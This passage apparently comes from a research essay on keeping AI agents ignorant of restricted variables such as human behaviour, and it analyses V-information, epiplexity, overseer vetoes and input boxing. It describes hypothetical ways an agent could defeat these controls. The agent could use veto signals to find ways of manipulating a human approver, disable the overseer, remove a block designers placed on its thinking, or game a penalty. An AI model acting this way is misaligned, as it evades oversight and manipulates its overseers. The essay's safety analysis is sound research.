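Choosing V is harder. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes a variable in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with it but low usable information. If the agent's policy can read such a form but the predictors in V cannot, training can hide F as it did with a weak critic. V therefore has to include at least everything the agent can compute. It should probably also include what a later version could compute, because an encrypted log is harmless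 only until somebody obtains the key or breaks the cipher. For a log that will exist for decades, ordinary mutual information is the better measure because it sets no limit on what future readers can compute.

V-information does not solve the problem of fixed mathematical facts either. If any predictor in V can give the right answer with certainty, optional ignorance requires V to contain one that gives that answer whatever its input. H_V(F) is then zero, and so is the V-information.

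The measure does help with a whole class of questions. Suppose F is a binary digit from the middle of the smaller prime factor of a randomly generated 600-digit public key. Given the key, the Shannon entropy of F is zero, but the uncertainty is close to 1 bit for predictors that cannot factor large numbers. A penalty based on V-information could therefore detect that an agent had learned to factor public keys, but not that it had settled one particular conjecture.

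### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. They consider every program P that runs within a time limit T and assigns probabilities to the data X, and choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, short for epistemic complexity, and represents the structure an observer would learn. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which represents the part the observer still cannot predict.

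For example, a secure random-number generator might expand a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits. The output looks random to an observer who has a realistic time limit and doesn't know the seed, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero, since the observer could learn no pattern from it.

Other computations create structure. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm have short descriptions, so standard information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet its network holds megabytes of superhuman strategy. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to measure this kind of knowledge.

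One of their experiments suggests how an agent could learn to infer F without being rewarded for it. They generated sequences of 512 symbols in which each symbol's probability depended only on the one before. The models received part of the table of probabilities and had to predict the sequence. The program that generated the data only looked up probabilities in the full table, but the models learned both to use the visible entries and to estimate the hidden ones from the symbols they had already seen. A world model trained to predict when the heating will come on could learn to infer occupancy for the same reason.

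Epiplexity alone would make a poor penalty, because it measures how much structure there is but not what the structure is about. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version, which allows the program to use a given model. Designers could take data about F and compare its epiplexity with and without access to the agent's network. If the network made the data much simpler to learn, it would presumably contain knowledge about F. Like the compression measure that Morris and colleagues used for memorisation, this comparison would not require many worlds with different values of F. Finzi and colleagues mention conditioning on a trained model but do not pursue it, and nobody appears to have tested it as a penalty.

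Another concern is that epiplexity can fall as computing power increases. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change together by one simple rule. Networks with little computing power had to learn many approximate regularities, such as how moving patterns collide, so epiplexity at first rose with computing power. Above a threshold, a network that could apply the rule step by step became the better choice, and epiplexity fell abruptly. A penalty on epiplexity could likewise fall just as an agent became able to simulate people directly instead of relying on rules of thumb about them.

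The time-bounded quantities do not obey the chain rule either. If Y is a hard-to-reverse scrambling of X, an observer that gets X first can easily compute Y, but one that gets Y first cannot work out X. Finzi and colleagues prove that the total time-bounded entropy is larger when Y comes first. A mutual-information penalty adds up to the same total in any order because of the chain rule. With a time-bounded penalty, an agent could reduce its total by choosing the order in which it learned things.

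### An overseer that vetoes computations

Another idea is to treat the result of a computation like an observation. In *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, TsviBT (2016) imagines a good predictor that has a store of results from earlier computations and gives probabilities for the outputs of computations too long for it to run. Computation X is informative about computation Y if adding X's result to the store changes the predictor's probabilities for Y.

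Suppose X and Y are unrelated, difficult computations that each output 0 or 1, and Z is X XOR Y. If the outputs were independent fair coin flips, Y alone would carry no information about Z. But a predictor that knows Y's result can spend all of its time on X, and might raise its probability for the correct value of Z from 0.5 to 0.8. That is an information gain of 0.278 bits, measured by KL divergence. TsviBT regards this difference from ordinary mutual information as an advantage, because knowing Y helps the predictor.

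Designers could use this measure to limit what an agent works out about people. Suppose a human in a sealed room approves or rejects the agent's plans, and the designers don't want the agent to predict the human's answers well enough to manipulate them. The agent must ask an overseer before it runs any substantial computation. The overseer checks how much the result would reduce a good predictor's uncertainty about the human's answers, and vetoes the computation if the reduction is too large. Otherwise the result goes into a store that the agent can use.

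The safety argument has four steps:

1. The predictor is at least as good as the agent at drawing conclusions from the store.
2. If the agent could predict the human from the store, the predictor could too.
3. The overseer has kept the predictor uncertain about the human.
4. The agent therefore cannot predict the human.

If the scheme worked, it would be better than a list of forbidden programs, because the agent could not evade it by rewriting a program or changing its output format. The agent could still use enormous amounts of computing power on subjects unrelated to people. But TsviBT did not think the scheme would work, and there are several strong objections to it.

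The predictor must recognise how every result in the store could be used, without being able to work out the human's answers by itself. If it could work them out, it would have no uncertainty left, so no computation would appear informative and the overseer would approve everything.

This balance also shifts as the store grows. Suppose the predictor gets one second of thinking time per stored result, so that it can take them all into account. An early result would take an hour to turn into a prediction of the human's answers, and the overseer approves it because the predictor doesn't yet have that long. Once the store contains 3,600 results, the predictor has an hour, and the early result has become informative. By then, the agent may also have had time to use it. TsviBT points out that with enough time the predictor could compute the human's answers even if nothing in the store were relevant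 to them.

The vetoes give the agent information. An agent with a hundred candidate methods for modelling the human could submit them all. If the overseer rejected only one, the agent would know which method was promising and could try to develop it with whatever thinking it is allowed to do without permission. Approvals also tell the agent which methods are not worth pursuing.

Useful computations also overlap with forbidden ones. A faster way to invert matrices would help an agent both design a drug and fit a model of human behaviour. The task itself overlaps with the restricted subject even more directly. Suppose the predictor initially gives a plan a 50% chance of approval, and the agent finds a version with a 99% chance. The agent has then learned 0.92 bits about the human's answer, even if it only wanted a good plan. The privacy funnel describes a similar loss for observations, but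 no comparable theory exists for calculating how much useful reasoning a given limit on forbidden reasoning would prevent.

The choice of measure also matters here. Suppose the human either says yes, or says no and gives one of 1,024 equally likely explanations. With even odds of approval, the predictor's entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits. If a computation reveals that the answer will be no, the entropy rises to 10 bits. An overseer that looked only for falls in entropy would approve the computation, although the agent would have learned what it needed to know about the plan. The KL divergence is 1 bit, so an overseer that used it would detect the change.

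Finally, an approved computation might be a capable agent that looks for weaknesses in the overseer. The overseer would also have to control observations, since the agent could read a forbidden result on another computer's screen. TsviBT therefore thinks a workable theory would need to measure the total information from observations and computations. The objections about growing thinking time and overlap with useful work seem the most serious, because they apply even to an agent that is not trying to evade the overseer.

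### Limiting everything that goes in

Input boxing instead assumes that the agent reasons perfectly. It limits only the total number of bits the agent has about the outside world, from its initial knowledge and its sensors. If an escape requires more information than the agent has, the agent cannot carry it out, however intelligent it is.

The idea draws on a theorem in control theory by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. Each bit that a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without looking. The theorem does not limit how much the controller can reduce entropy without looking. For example, the energy agent can remove all uncertainty about occupancy by setting off the fire alarm, without observing anything. A limit on its inputs would not prevent this.

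A common objection is that a short password can unlock a long message, so a few bits can give the agent access to much more information. Proponents of input boxing reply that the password is useful only if the agent can read the message, which must also come through its inputs. If the limit covers both, the agent can't use the password to get around it.

The reply also works if the message is already inside the box. Suppose the agent holds an encrypted file with 8 billion bits of entropy, and the key has 128 bits. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so the encrypted file leaves at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the message. Nearly all of the information therefore counted towards the limit when the file arrived. A real agent couldn't read the message without the key, but the limit remains valid because it is calculated on the pessimistic assumption that the agent could have tried every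 key.

Because of that pessimism, designers must count every encrypted file and every unexplained flicker in a camera image, since voices and magnetic fields can leave faint traces in a sensor's readings. They must also count what the agent knew at the start. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with a billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits before it observes anything. A limit on total information also limits permitted knowledge as much as restricted knowledge, as do the bounds based on known noise. The method's advocates suggest limiting only information relevant to dangerous actions, but acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee.

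Input boxing also does not protect a restricted mathematical fact, because a perfect reasoner would know it without any input. The overseer was meant to cover such facts, but it would need a predictor that nobody knows how to build.

### Who checks for the forbidden knowledge

Training a critic requires examples of F, so somebody must already have the knowledge that the agent is not supposed to acquire. Occupancy examples are easy to get, because a simulator can supply the true values and each house's residents know whether they are at home. But if nobody has yet discovered a dangerous weapon design, the agent's designers cannot label its internal states as containing the design or not. They therefore cannot train the critic, or estimate V-information, which requires the same labels.

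Designers could substitute known designs and hope that the critic generalises to undiscovered ones. The critic would then detect some of the relevant expertise, but would be least reliable for the most original discoveries. The collection of examples would also be dangerous, and an agent that gained access to it could learn the designs without having to discover them.

An overseer that judges individual computations has a version of this problem. TsviBT considers an overseer meant to stop an AI system from running simulations detailed enough to suffer. To decide whether a proposed computation contains such a simulation, the overseer might have to analyze it in enough detail to create one itself. Similarly, an overseer that checks whether a computation would help predict people must be fairly good at predicting people, so the system would still contain a human model, in the overseer instead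 of the agent.

Christiano objects more broadly to relying on ignorance. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, he worries about "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works, because safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a machine-learning system that keeps becoming more sophisticated. He contrasts this with hiding a secret key or giving the defender an advantage in computing power. He prefers methods that work even if the AI system understands people and its own training.

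The force of this objection depends on the restricted variable. Residents come and go, so the agent learns only a little about tonight's occupancy from yesterday's leak, and an alarm code can be changed after a leak. Human nature stays much the same, so the agent can keep accumulating evidence about it, and the designers cannot change it after a leak. Christiano's concern is therefore strongest for variables like human nature, which matter most in the safety arguments.

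However, he thought moderate leakage might be acceptable, though it would make him uncomfortable, and he could imagine returning to the approach if others failed. The case for avoiding human models may also survive some leakage. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation between the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah. Shah says in his summary that the main safety reason is that the thinking of a system that does not model people is much further from manipulating them. An agent that would need much more reasoning to manipulate anyone is safer than one that already has a detailed model of its operators, even if neither is completely ignorant.

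A capable agent might also notice that it is avoiding a subject. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a system whose designers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case one of them influences its decisions. The system notices a strange block whenever it tries to think about the subject. Its designers most likely installed the block to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence could have done so to hide its own interference. Because the system values people and wants to be sure that its instructions really come from them, it feels obliged to remove the block and check.

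The post's author admits that this is a single scenario, with "lots of obvious valid objections" to generalising from it. The author proposes instead making the system able to resist such influence safely, but has no idea how to do that. The scenario also depends on a system that can inspect and modify itself, and that distrusts the origin of its own design. The scenario is a reason to doubt that a block would be permanent, but not strong evidence that every capable agent would remove one.

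How much reason an agent has to keep a restriction depends on the type of restriction. A planner that still loses reward for learning about F has a reason to keep the penalty, because learning about F after removing the penalty would still count as a loss under its current objective. If a retention penalty applied only during training, the trained agent may have no preference against learning about F. It might notice that it predicts hot-water use worse than its data should allow, and try to find out why. An overseer's veto gives the agent even less reason to cooperate, since the agent may still want the result of the forbidden computation and could get it by disabling the overseer.
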